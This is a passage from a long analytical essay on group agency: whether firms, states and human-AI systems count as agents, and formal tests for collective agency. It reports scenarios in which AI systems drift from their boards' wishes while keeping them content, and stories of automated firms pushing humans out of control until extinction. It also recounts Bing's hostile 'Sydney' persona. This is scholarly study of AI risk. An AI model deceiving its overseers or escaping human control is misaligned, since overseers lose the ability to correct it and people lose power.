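List and Pettit describe how members' opinions turn into a group's opinions. Jan Kulveit wants a theory that covers more of what happens between members and the group. He calls his subject hierarchical agency, meaning systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents.

Above all, he wants the theory to represent both levels with the same kind of mathematical object. He gives an example of a theory that fails, in which agents vote and the result is a contract. A contract isn't an agent, so the theory cannot describe what the contract believes or how it would vote in a larger body. If a group of agents always formed another agent, the same mathematics would apply to employees in a department, departments in a company and companies in a trade association.

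Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency by reducing its members' agency. For example, a company might try to make its employees more loyal because loyal employees serve its other goals. Similarly, if the electrical chain's head office took away the regional managers' right to reject price cuts, the company could run the same campaign in every town, but each manager could do less than before. Someone who studied only the company would see an agent becoming more capable, and might not notice what the managers had lost.

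He applies the idea to single minds too. Some people suppress many of their own motives, which he calls an "internal dictatorship". He tries instead to find arrangements that all his desires can trust. An AI system may likewise contain parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. He hopes a good theory could explain what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

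No such theory exists yet, and Kulveit compares the subject today with the study of conflict before game theory. He considers Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames a good attempt, but better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. He finds active inference more promising. This theory from neuroscience describes both perception and action as ways to reduce surprise. It expresses nearly everything as beliefs, so the two levels could have the same form.

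A reviewer of Kulveit's post, who was not entirely convinced that hierarchies are the right frame, offered a toy model of when several agents form a single agent. In this model, a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the only best choice. This requirement excludes the agent, mentioned earlier, that values all outcomes equally.

Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both toss the coin. Each player's choice can be intentional. If a player wants to match the other's coin and expects the other to counter any fixed choice, heads and tails are sure to lose, while a toss wins half the time. Now treat the pair as one agent with a utility function *u*. The four possible results are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is

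¼ [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

Whatever the pair wants, it could do at least as well by choosing its favourite result directly as by tossing two coins, because the expected value of the tosses is an average and cannot exceed the value of the best result. In this example, only the individual players have goals.

The model, which its inventor calls extremely simplistic, attributes collective intentions too readily in other cases. If both players choose heads, the pair counts as having a collective intention even if the two have never met, because a pair that preferred two heads would have made the same choices. A single choice by each player is too little evidence of a collective intention. Pettit's condition helps to exclude such cases, since two strangers who both chose heads would probably not find a new way to produce two heads if someone changed the game.

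### Corporations and states as superhuman agents

If organisations are agents, some of them can already do things that no human being can. *The other superintelligence*, a personal essay, makes this argument about countries and cultures. People fear that a superintelligent AI would have goals nobody fully understood, and that nobody could stop it from pursuing them. The essay argues that this is already true of a country, because no citizen knows all its goals or can stop it alone. Even a dictator needs followers, who are themselves a collective. Countries also control their members through laws, and cultures do so through norms, such as the one that makes many Americans feel guilty when they are unproductive.

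The essay's opening example only weakly supports treating the system as an agent. More than 6,500 people presented work at the conference, funded by hundreds of independent organisations and with only "loosely related goals". Their collective intelligence is impressive, but by Pettit's standard they aren't an agent, although the European Space Agency, which held the conference, might be one. The essay also says that groups have more intelligence, goal-seeking and agency than individuals. Intelligence may grow with numbers in some tasks, but a crowd of a million people does not have more of a common goal than a group of ten.

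The argument works better for a single organisation with its own procedures. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no employee could design alone, work on thousands of parts at once, and continue for decades as its engineers retire. It is superhuman in the breadth of its knowledge and in how long it can work on a task.

A common reply is that such organisations still think at human speed and that their members disagree. A thousand people can do a thousand separate tasks at once, but extra people help little when each step depends on the one before, and somebody still has to think of the difficult ideas. Members also compete for budgets and hide bad news. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who chose their moves by vote, in an internet game that lasted about four months.

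List's view that a group can be an agent despite disagreement among its members does not answer this reply, which is about how capable the agent is. A company that argues for a year about whether to enter a market may have a real goal and still pursue it slowly and clumsily.

### How far AI members remove these limits

AI members can make an organisation faster, but only up to a point if people still approve its decisions. Suppose the electrical chain needs ten days to launch a price campaign: six for analysis and drafting, and four for managers to approve it. If AI agents do the analysis and drafting in an hour, the launch still takes just over four days, so it is about two and a half times as fast. Better software would hardly help after that. To speed up further, the company would have to shorten or drop the approvals. Whether it does so is partly its own choice, but a rival that reacts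 overnight would put it under pressure, and keeping the approvals may become expensive.

Disagreement is harder to judge. A company can give a thousand copies of one model the same instructions without worrying that they will compete for promotion. But the copies may still work against one another if their tasks conflict. A program assigned to empty the warehouse will push prices down, and one assigned to protect profit margins will push them up, even if both run on the same model. Copies that agree may be making the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training and experience.

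Adding copies of an AI doesn't necessarily make the organisation cleverer either. In Tran and Kiela's tests, teams of AI agents mostly did no better than a single agent with the same amount of computing. The agents were answering reasoning questions rather than running a company, but the result is a reason not to assume that a firm with a million AI workers would be exceptionally intelligent, even though it could do an enormous amount of ordinary work.

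Human members can also limit an organisation by refusing to cooperate. To use an illegal pricing scheme, the chain needs managers who will go along with it. If a program that approves whatever it receives replaced them, the company could do things that its staff would have prevented. This would be a clear case of a whole gaining agency while its members lose it. It would not happen if the AI agents also refused, so much depends on how their developers train them and who is allowed to change their instructions.

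The argument from human limits is therefore much weaker where the work is digital and nobody has to approve it. It is stronger where a company depends on people's consent, or on physical work that takes as long as it did before. For example, an organisation could become superhuman at setting prices without building warehouses any faster.

### Whether "the company wants" is only shorthand

A sceptic can accept that organisations are powerful but deny that they want anything. List considers the objection that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. His general answer is the argument from indispensability given earlier. The discursive dilemma provides a more specific answer. Two of the three directors think the company shouldn't buy the Leeds shops, but under the premise-based procedure the company thinks it should,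 so the company's view can't be shorthand for what most directors think.

But it could be shorthand. If we know the procedure and how each director votes on P and Q, we can work out the company's decision without assuming that the company has a mind. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes this kind of objection to List and Pettit, who observe that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief about one matter may depend on its members' beliefs about others. From this they infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody can predict a group's attitudes from facts about its members. The paper calls the inference invalid. The Leeds case seems to support this criticism, because both observations are true of the board and yet its decision is easy to predict from the votes.

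In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that looking at how individuals interact within a group undermines the case for real group agents. Tactical voting shows how it could do so. Ben believes that the shops would be profitable but the loan would be expensive, so he doesn't want the company to buy them. If he knows that the board will vote only on P and Q, and expects Anna and Carla to vote sincerely, he can vote against P as well as Q. P then fails by two to one and the company stays out of Leeds. The minutes record that the company considers the shops unprofitable, although two of the three directors believe they would make money.

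Now suppose the bank offers a very cheap loan. An analyst who treats the company as an agent, and takes its beliefs from the minutes, will predict that it still won't buy, because cheap credit doesn't make the shops profitable. An analyst who knows Ben will correctly predict that he will change his vote and the company will buy, and she doesn't need to attribute a mind to the company to do so.

This weakens the argument from voting procedures, but the example favours the sceptic because it involves three directors whose private views we know. A competitor of a company with 40,000 employees and several hundred AI agents has no such information, and any she gathered would go out of date as people left and the company replaced its software. If the company keeps pursuing the same goal through these changes, she can predict more from that goal than from individual opinions. That is a good reason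 to use the agent model, though by itself it shows only that the model is a useful shorthand.

List's stronger claim, that the goal is really the company's, also requires that a sceptic cannot explain the same behaviour another way. Suppose the chain replaces Anna, Ben and Carla, and the new board sets out to win the Leeds market by opening shops of its own. Knowing that the company wanted Leeds would have helped someone predict this, while knowing the old directors would not. But if both boards received a bonus for every new customer in the north of England, a sceptic could have predicted it from the bonus too.

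## The case for treating the system as a distributed process

When two successive boards pursue the same market because both receive the same bonus, an observer learns more by studying the bonus scheme than by studying the directors. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, looks for similar patterns in whole economies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to run the same course whichever agents carry out the steps. He thinks a few of them could end in human extinction, although no single person, company or AI system would be the cause.

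### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust, because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and she hurries to catch up. It also doesn't depend on who does what. The people in front choose the route and those behind follow, but they can change places on the way and the group still arrives.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, emphasises these roles in a comment posted as tkgilbert. To explain a market failure, he would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether an industry is likely to capture its regulator. He thinks the answers explain more than the conduct of particular firms does.

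It can be easier to talk a whole group out of walking to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay away. Critch suspects the same is true of some dangers from AI. Shutting down or aligning one company's system might achieve little while every other company faces the same pressures, and it might even be harder than changing those pressures.

The restaurant is an awkward example for the process model, though, because every walker wants to get there. Treating the group as an agent that wants dinner would predict its route quite well. Critch's longer stories support his point better because nobody in them aims at the outcome.

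### The production web

In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of ordinary language. Software companies use it to build assistants that recommend more profitable decisions based on a firm's cash flow and communications. Managers find that the assistants can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use the assistants fall behind, so they spread to nearly every industry.

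The most automated firms make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotics eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Most of their human workers retire with generous payments. The web sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

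Critch retells the story with different actors taking the steps:

| Version | What the software replaces first | How money and regulation fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Firms abandon slow human banks for digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineers | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers | Banks automate themselves; governments demand reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs or lose importance |
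| 1d | Brokers, as automated organisations arrange deals for a share of the profit | The organisations give away houses and influence the news, so governments are slow to oppose them |

The first three versions unfold gradually, while the fourth gets out of control in little more than a year. All four end with human extinction. Critch attributes this outcome to competitive pressure to produce, which is present whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

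He tells a similar pair of stories about war. In one, two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. In the other, officers watch the screens under public orders to do the same. A false alarm destroys the world in both stories because each country relies on the threat of retaliation to deter the other.

The stories illustrate what an agent-agnostic process would be, but they are not evidence that one exists, since Critch chose the endings. A well-known counterexample to the war story is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a satellite warning of American missiles, judged it false and reported a malfunction. Another officer might have reported an attack. Who fills a role can matter a great deal if the role leaves room for judgement, so a process becomes more agent-agnostic as its rules or software remove that room.

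One reviewer of the post also doubted that firms adopt the most efficient methods as reliably as the stories require. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

### Control loops and two explanations of one disaster

Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop that keeps it going by correcting departures from some course. In the production web, competition acts as this loop. A firm that keeps people in charge of its deals takes longer over them and loses business to faster rivals. It can then copy them or shrink, and either way the automated share of the economy rises.

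A small calculation shows that this can happen without any firm changing its methods. Suppose automated firms have half of an industry's sales and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the others grow by 2 per cent. After twenty years the automated firms' share is

1.10²⁰ / (1.10²⁰ + 1.02²⁰) ≈ 0.82.

Someone who interviewed every manager in the industry might find nobody who had decided to automate it.

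Critch compares two explanations of the disaster. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none bearing the main responsibility. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that excluded people from control and then drove them extinct. He considers both correct, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

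The two explanations lead to different remedies. Under the first, the remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing people aside. Under the second, it is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for firms to deal with one another more cooperatively. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. He also points out that robust processes can be good. He admires organisations that rarely have serious accidents, and credits their procedures and control loops. For instance, flight operations on an aircraft carrier stay fairly safe although the crew changes constantly.

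He declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. His aim is to draw attention to control loops outside the usual cast of people, companies and AI systems. For readers who do want to call them agents, he offers an informal definition. A process that runs on "host agents" is itself an agent if it meets two conditions:

- The boundary between the process and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the host agents.
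- The process tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at one of the hosts.

A company could meet the first condition by including what its managers do at work but not what they do at home.

### Whether aligned firms would prevent it

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano were among the readers who disagreed in the comments. They thought the firms in the story do harm for the ordinary reason that their AI systems don't do what the firms' owners want. A firm that served its shareholders would work to secure the air and water they need. It could still automate everything and trade with other automated firms. Competition may force firms to produce and invest a lot, but it doesn't determine how they use the proceeds.

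Critch might answer that firms which spend anything on people will lose to firms which reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect far too slow to matter. He estimated that an owner who saves 95 per cent while the average is 99 would lose about half of her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. On the simple assumption that wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is smaller still. She would keep

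10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of her original share, or 69 per cent.

In his reply, Critch describes an automated chief executive that starts out well aligned and regularly consults its board. The board notices that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the chief executive to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Boards at other companies do the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may be an obstacle. All the owners end up with less control than they wanted, even though each step followed their instructions.

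He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Although 0.9999 is very close to 1, raising it to the power of a million gives practically zero. The analogy is a fair warning about small errors that build up, but it applies only if nobody corrects them along the way.

Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a chief executive keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. By this point the two men largely agreed about what the chief executive does, but disagreed about whether to blame its design or the competition that made the board give up its meetings. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much time the meetings take. A careful firm loses little if a few hours a month are enough, but if meetings take days while rivals close deals in minutes, the firm will have to choose between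 control and sales however well the chief executive is designed.

Governments could make that choice easier by slowing all the firms at once. One commenter argued that a few powerful governments and the companies under their authority could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn leaders that unregulated AI could kill them too. Critch was less confident that rival powers would agree in time. His scenario therefore depends on cooperation failing between states as well as between companies.

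### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning beyond firms to culture and the state. Jan Kulveit, the lead author, also wants a theory of agents made of agents, but this paper is about a loss of human influence that nobody has planned. It begins by claiming that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also simply by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

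Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. People mostly have money to spend because they do useful work. If AI does that work instead, wages disappear, strikes lose their force, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Redistribution might keep people comfortable while they direct an ever smaller share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In one of the paper's illustrations, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so anyone watching wages for a warning would get it late.

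**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such ideas alive. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues say the episode did little harm.

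Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines would depend much less on its citizens.

These changes can reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The income replaces lost wages, but it makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby governments and advertise to the public, as tobacco firms did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could gradually lose their influence even if every AI system did what its immediate users asked and none schemed or seized power.

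Some of their evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. These states need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions before it found oil. Even oil states have always needed human soldiers, so nobody has observed the extreme case of a state that needs none.

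*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that people gradually lose power while AI progress continues uninterrupted. This criticism is especially relevant to a process model, which should include the reactions of everyone in the network. People who lose their jobs may riot, elect governments that restrict AI, or stop buying the goods whose profits fund further AI development. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down this resistance, but that is a forecast about whether competitive pressure will be stronger than public resistance.

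They use the language of agents as well as processes, warning that states might become "self-serving entities" that optimise for their own persistence and power. The two descriptions are compatible if they apply at different levels. A state or a company may pursue a goal, while the combined drift of economy, culture and government is nobody's goal. They still want to align the whole system, and call for research into "ecosystem alignment".

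Estimates of how likely this is are personal judgements. In the 2021 comments, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which he estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

### Large models as social technology

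Critch and Kulveit both treat AI systems as capable actors and ask what happens when many of them compete. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, doubt that the models are actors at all. They call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and see a large model as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated.

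Farrell and colleagues compare language models with the older technologies of writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. All of these condense what many people know or want. When frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Leeds buys less of it without hearing about the frost. A tax office reduces a year of a household's finances to a few numbers on a form. A language model likewise condenses an enormous amount of writing, so that someone can get an answer without knowing who first worked it out.

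In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, agrees with Gopnik that a language model is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind. He describes markets, corporations and states as distributed information-processing systems that "actually run on human beings". A market needs living people to buy and sell, whereas a language model processes things people have already written. The later essay *AI as Social Technology* repeats that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

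If this is right, a combined system of people and AI is mostly one social technology connected to others. The electrical chain's language model would be part of its filing system, and an investigator would ask whose information the model condenses and what it leaves out. These questions are useful even to someone who thinks the chain is an agent.

But the comparison with bureaucracies doesn't rule out agency, because List and Pettit treat courts, companies and states as agents. Someone who accepts their argument could agree that a large model resembles a bureaucracy and still conclude that it may have goals. A model also differs from a program built around it. A model that summarises customer reviews works much like a catalogue. If the chain gives the same model a sales target, control of prices and a record of what worked last month, the program may be easier to predict from its target than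 from the model's training text.

### Intelligence that grows like a city

James Evans, another of the four, has since taken a different view of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) readily write about AI agents and expect trillions of them. But they reject the idea that AI will become one enormous mind, and expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through many different minds that cooperate, compete and argue.

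They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language allowed people to build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people across generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so in this respect the system was more intelligent than he was.

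Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who work in a research team at Google, find something similar inside single AI models. They draw on a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced exchanges between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved, which suggests that the internal debate helps produce the better answers. Models also became more conversational when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

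Evans and colleagues infer that AI should advance through richer societies of people and machines. An agent with a difficult problem might copy itself, give the copies different tasks and combine their results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same again. But their evidence about reasoning models also fits the opposite view, that a system containing many perspectives can still act as one agent. The debate takes place inside one model, which then gives one answer. This may help explain why single agents usually kept up with teams in Tran and Kiela's tests, since a model that produces an internal debate already has some of the benefits of a team.

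They also concede that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency that no individual member can fully control", and they expect that something similar might emerge from billions of people and AI systems. So they accept that groups can be agents, but deny that everything will merge into one. A city, for example, can have a council with a housing policy and a football club that aims to win the league, but few people would try to predict the growth of its suburbs from the goals of the city as a whole.

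They consider roles as important as Gilbert does. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined positions, whoever fills them. They want similar institutions for AI agents and call this approach institutional alignment. But the court is also one of List and Pettit's standard examples of a group agent. So having replaceable members doesn't count against a group's agency and may even support it, because an organisation that dissolved whenever a member left would struggle to pursue a goal for long.

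### Whether a self-correcting process is already an agent

The robustness that Critch looks for is a problem for the process model, because something that returns to its course after a disturbance looks as if it is trying to get somewhere. Even the group walking to the restaurant seems to be an agent by his own informal definition. The walk involves the walkers' feet and sense of direction but not their plans for tomorrow, and it continues if one of them wanders off. Competitive pressure in the production web also seems to qualify.

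Most people would want a definition of an agent that requires more than self-correction, because self-correction is very common. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but it cannot close the open window that is letting the cold in. Pettit's stricter definition requires a group agent to make new plans when its old ones fail.

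The production web seems to pass this stricter test as well. If a law stopped firms from automating management, they would automate engineering, and if banks were too slow, firms would find another way to pay. An observer who assumed that the web "wants" more production could predict both changes. Defenders of the process model can reply that all the inventiveness comes from the firms, and that each firm's desire to stay in business, together with the rules of competition, explains what the web does.

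That reply needs some care, since a person's inventiveness also comes from her parts, and nobody concludes from this that she has no goals. Nobody can predict a friend's holiday plans from her neurons, so her wishes are indispensable to the prediction. In a market, however, an observer can find out the firms' aims and reason from them. This makes the market's supposed goal dispensable in List's sense, at least as long as the firms remain easy to understand. If they became as opaque as Critch imagines, with objectives hidden in large networks of parameters, an observer might predict the market better by treating it as having a goal of its own.

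One way to separate the two models is to remove the incentive. Suppose governments agreed on a tax that cancelled the advantage of making deals without human approval. If the process model is right, the race should stop, because no firm would gain by continuing. If the web is an agent with production as its goal, it should look for a way round the tax. Lobbying against the tax would fit both models, however, because individual firms might also lobby to protect their own profits. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies building AI already have a reason to resist regulation.

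Better evidence would be a member's sacrifice for the benefit of the whole. The electrical chain's head office can order the Leeds manager to send her best stock to York, even if it costs her the bonus. Nothing in the production web makes a mining firm give up its profit so that a rival can produce more, and a firm that did so regularly would fall behind the others. A defender of the process model could still explain the manager's obedience by her contract and salary, but the chain would still have a way to put the whole before one of its parts, which the web lacks.

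## The case for letting prediction decide

The two models predict different results from a tax that cancelled the profit from automated deals. Some researchers would use experiments like this tax to decide between the models. On their view, a group is a collective agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts what it does, especially when somebody changes something. The answer can then differ from group to group and be a matter of degree. Changes are the best test because rival models, like the two explanations of the electrical chain's March price cut, often make the same predictions until something changes.

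Jan Kulveit applies this idea informally when he asks whether it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards a collective. Jørgensen and colleagues formalise it mathematically in an approach they call "black-box", because it ignores what goes on in the members' heads. On this approach, a group qualifies as an agent by its behaviour alone, whereas many philosophers of collective action require members to share intentions or to think about one another's minds.

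### Agents adapt when consequences change

The mathematics builds on earlier work about single agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as something that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plumber could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

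Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. A mouse that has noticed will head left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips to the wrong side, it should head away from the cheese. An observer who sees both switches can rule out simpler descriptions. "It likes the right-hand side" predicts neither switch, and "it walks towards cheese" predicts only the first.

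A thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. If someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would keep switching the new unit on in a cold room and make the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues hold that for most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally isn't. In the electrical chain, a pricing program with fixed rules may not be an agent by itself, but it may be one together with the staff who rewrite its rules after a bad quarter.

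### Causal games and rational response

Jørgensen and colleagues use a causal game to describe a group. This is a diagram of who decides what, in which squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, and arrows show what influences what. Each item has a mechanism, which specifies how it depends on the items that influence it. For a decision, the mechanism is a policy, such as "undercut the rival by two per cent", and for demand, it is the number of washing machines customers buy at each price.

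Mechanisms can depend on one another. If customers become more sensitive to price and a manager hears about it, she may change her policy, so the diagram has an arrow from the customers' mechanism to hers. There is no arrow if nothing that happens to the customers would change her policy.

A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function if, whatever mechanisms everyone else has, her policy is one that a rational person with that utility function could adopt. In the main version of this definition, her policy must be what game theorists call a best response: no other policy would give her a higher expected utility while everyone else's policies stay the same. One good decision is not enough, because the definition covers every setting in the model.

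A utility function that gives every outcome the same value still makes everything count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two settings even though it observes the same thing in both. The rock fails because it sits there whatever the pipe is like. But the requirement is weak. A manager who drew a new pricing rule out of a hat whenever costs changed would pass, since she behaves differently in different settings and any behaviour is rational under a constant utility, so an analyst also has to name a goal that rules out some reactions.

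Goal-directedness can also be scored on a scale, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does for single agents. For each achievable level of success at a goal, its method finds the most random policies that would reach that level, then checks how accurately the best-fitting one predicts the actual behaviour. A high score means that the behaviour is unlikely to have done so well by accident. However, a system can also score highly by doing as badly as possible, because consistent failure is predictable too. For example, a company whose every decision lost customers might count as strongly directed at market share. The paper concedes that such a system should perhaps get a negative score.

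### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

An analyst applies the test to a group by comparing two models. The detailed model of the electrical chain includes every manager and program, and the simple one includes a single agent called the company. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if it makes the same predictions, including about the effects of interventions.

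The analyst needs two translations. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by averaging the prices in all the shops. The other turns detailed interventions into simple ones. If head office doubles the bonus that thirty managers get for each sale, this might translate to "the company now cares more about volume".

She can then get to a prediction by two routes. She can make the change in the detailed model, let everyone respond, and simplify the result. Or she can simplify the change first, make it in the simple model, and let the single agent respond. The simple model is valid if both routes always lead to the same place:

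*P*(τ(*V*) after change *y*) = *P*\*(*V*\* after change ω(*y*)).

Here *V* stands for everything that happens in the detailed model and *V*\* for everything that happens in the simple one. τ translates outcomes, and ω translates changes. *P* and *P*\* are the probabilities in the two models.

Suppose the doubled bonus leads managers to approve more cuts, and the average price falls by six per cent. The routes agree if a company that cares more about volume would also cut prices by six per cent. They must also agree for every other change the analyst has translated, such as a rise in the cost of steel, and when nobody changes anything.

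In a strong abstraction, every change possible in the simple model corresponds to at least one change in the detailed model. Without this requirement, an analyst could ask what the company would do if it stopped caring about profit, even though nobody could say what changes to its staff and software would bring that about.

No real company will match a simple model exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues allow approximate matches and think the right way to measure the error depends on the application.

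### The actor and the critic

They first apply the test to a standard type of learning program called actor-critic. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Neither part has the goal of getting reward, but the program as a whole behaves as if it had that goal.

This caused a puzzle for a method that infers a system's incentives from a diagram. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano raised it in 2019. In one apparently reasonable diagram, the critic is the only agent. Its goal is accuracy, and the state of the world does not lie on the path from its predictions to that goal. The method therefore implies that the program has no incentive to influence the world, which is plainly wrong in practice. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram, with one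 agent whose goal is reward, would also be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues say this suggestion came without an argument, and they supply a proof.

Suppose a program chooses between a plain and a bright banner for a website. Visitors stay with probability 0.2 if the banner is plain and 0.7 if it is bright, and the program gets a reward of 1 when a visitor stays. The critic predicts rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor chooses the bright banner. The owner then turns the site into a help page and rewards the program when visitors leave quickly. Once the critic has learned this, it predicts 0.8 for plain and 0.3 for bright, and the actor switches to plain.

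An analyst who had never heard of the critic could have predicted both choices by assuming a single agent that wants reward. The same holds for any other numbers. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the chances of a reward when a visitor leaves or stays, and let *s* be the chance that a visitor stays with a given banner. The critic's prediction for that banner is

*r*₀(1 − *s*) + *r*₁*s*.

This is also the expected reward a single agent would calculate. Both models compare the same two numbers, so they make the same choice whatever the visitors and owner do.

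The proof does not cover changes to the critic, because the one-agent model has no critic. If an engineer made the critic praise the bright banner regardless of results, the actor would show the bright banner, and the one-agent model could not predict this. So the program is a single agent with respect to changes in its surroundings, but not with respect to tampering with its parts.

### Members that never adapt

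The framework can also rule collective agency out. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- Each member whose decisions make up the group's action keeps the same policy, whatever happens to the mechanisms around it.
- The simplification keeps apart all the different situations that the group can observe.

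Any two settings of the simple model correspond to two settings of the detailed one. The members follow the same policies in both settings, so they do the same things when they observe the same things. If the simplification preserves what they observe, the group also does the same things in both settings, so it never adapts.

A fixed policy can still produce new behaviour every day. For example, a program that always matches the lowest price in town will keep changing its prices without changing its rule. By this result, a hundred such programs do not form a collective agent, however complicated their prices look.

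The condition about observations is easy to violate. Suppose a company's program matches price cuts by discount stores and ignores cuts by department stores. In one year, discount stores make nine of every ten cuts, so the program matches 90 per cent of all cuts. The next year they make only two in ten, so it matches 20 per cent. An analyst whose model records only that "a rival cut its price" would think the company had become less aggressive, although its rule never changed.

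The result also corrects a weakness in the matching-pennies model, the coin-tossing example from the review of Kulveit's post. That model covers only one joint choice, so by its standard even two strangers who both happen to show heads have a collective intention.

Jørgensen and colleagues look at what the players do across many settings. If two strangers show heads whatever the payoffs are, their policies are fixed, so together they do not form a non-trivial agent. If both switched to tails when someone offered a prize for two tails, they might form such an agent, though each could just want her own share of the prize.

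The reviewer's model does have the advantage of applying to any part of a larger group. The analyst treats the chosen members' decisions as one joint decision and the other members as part of the surroundings. In the electrical chain, for example, the northern managers might have a collective intention that the staff and programs as a whole lack. The drawback is the number of combinations, since even ten members can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

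### Members with the same goal

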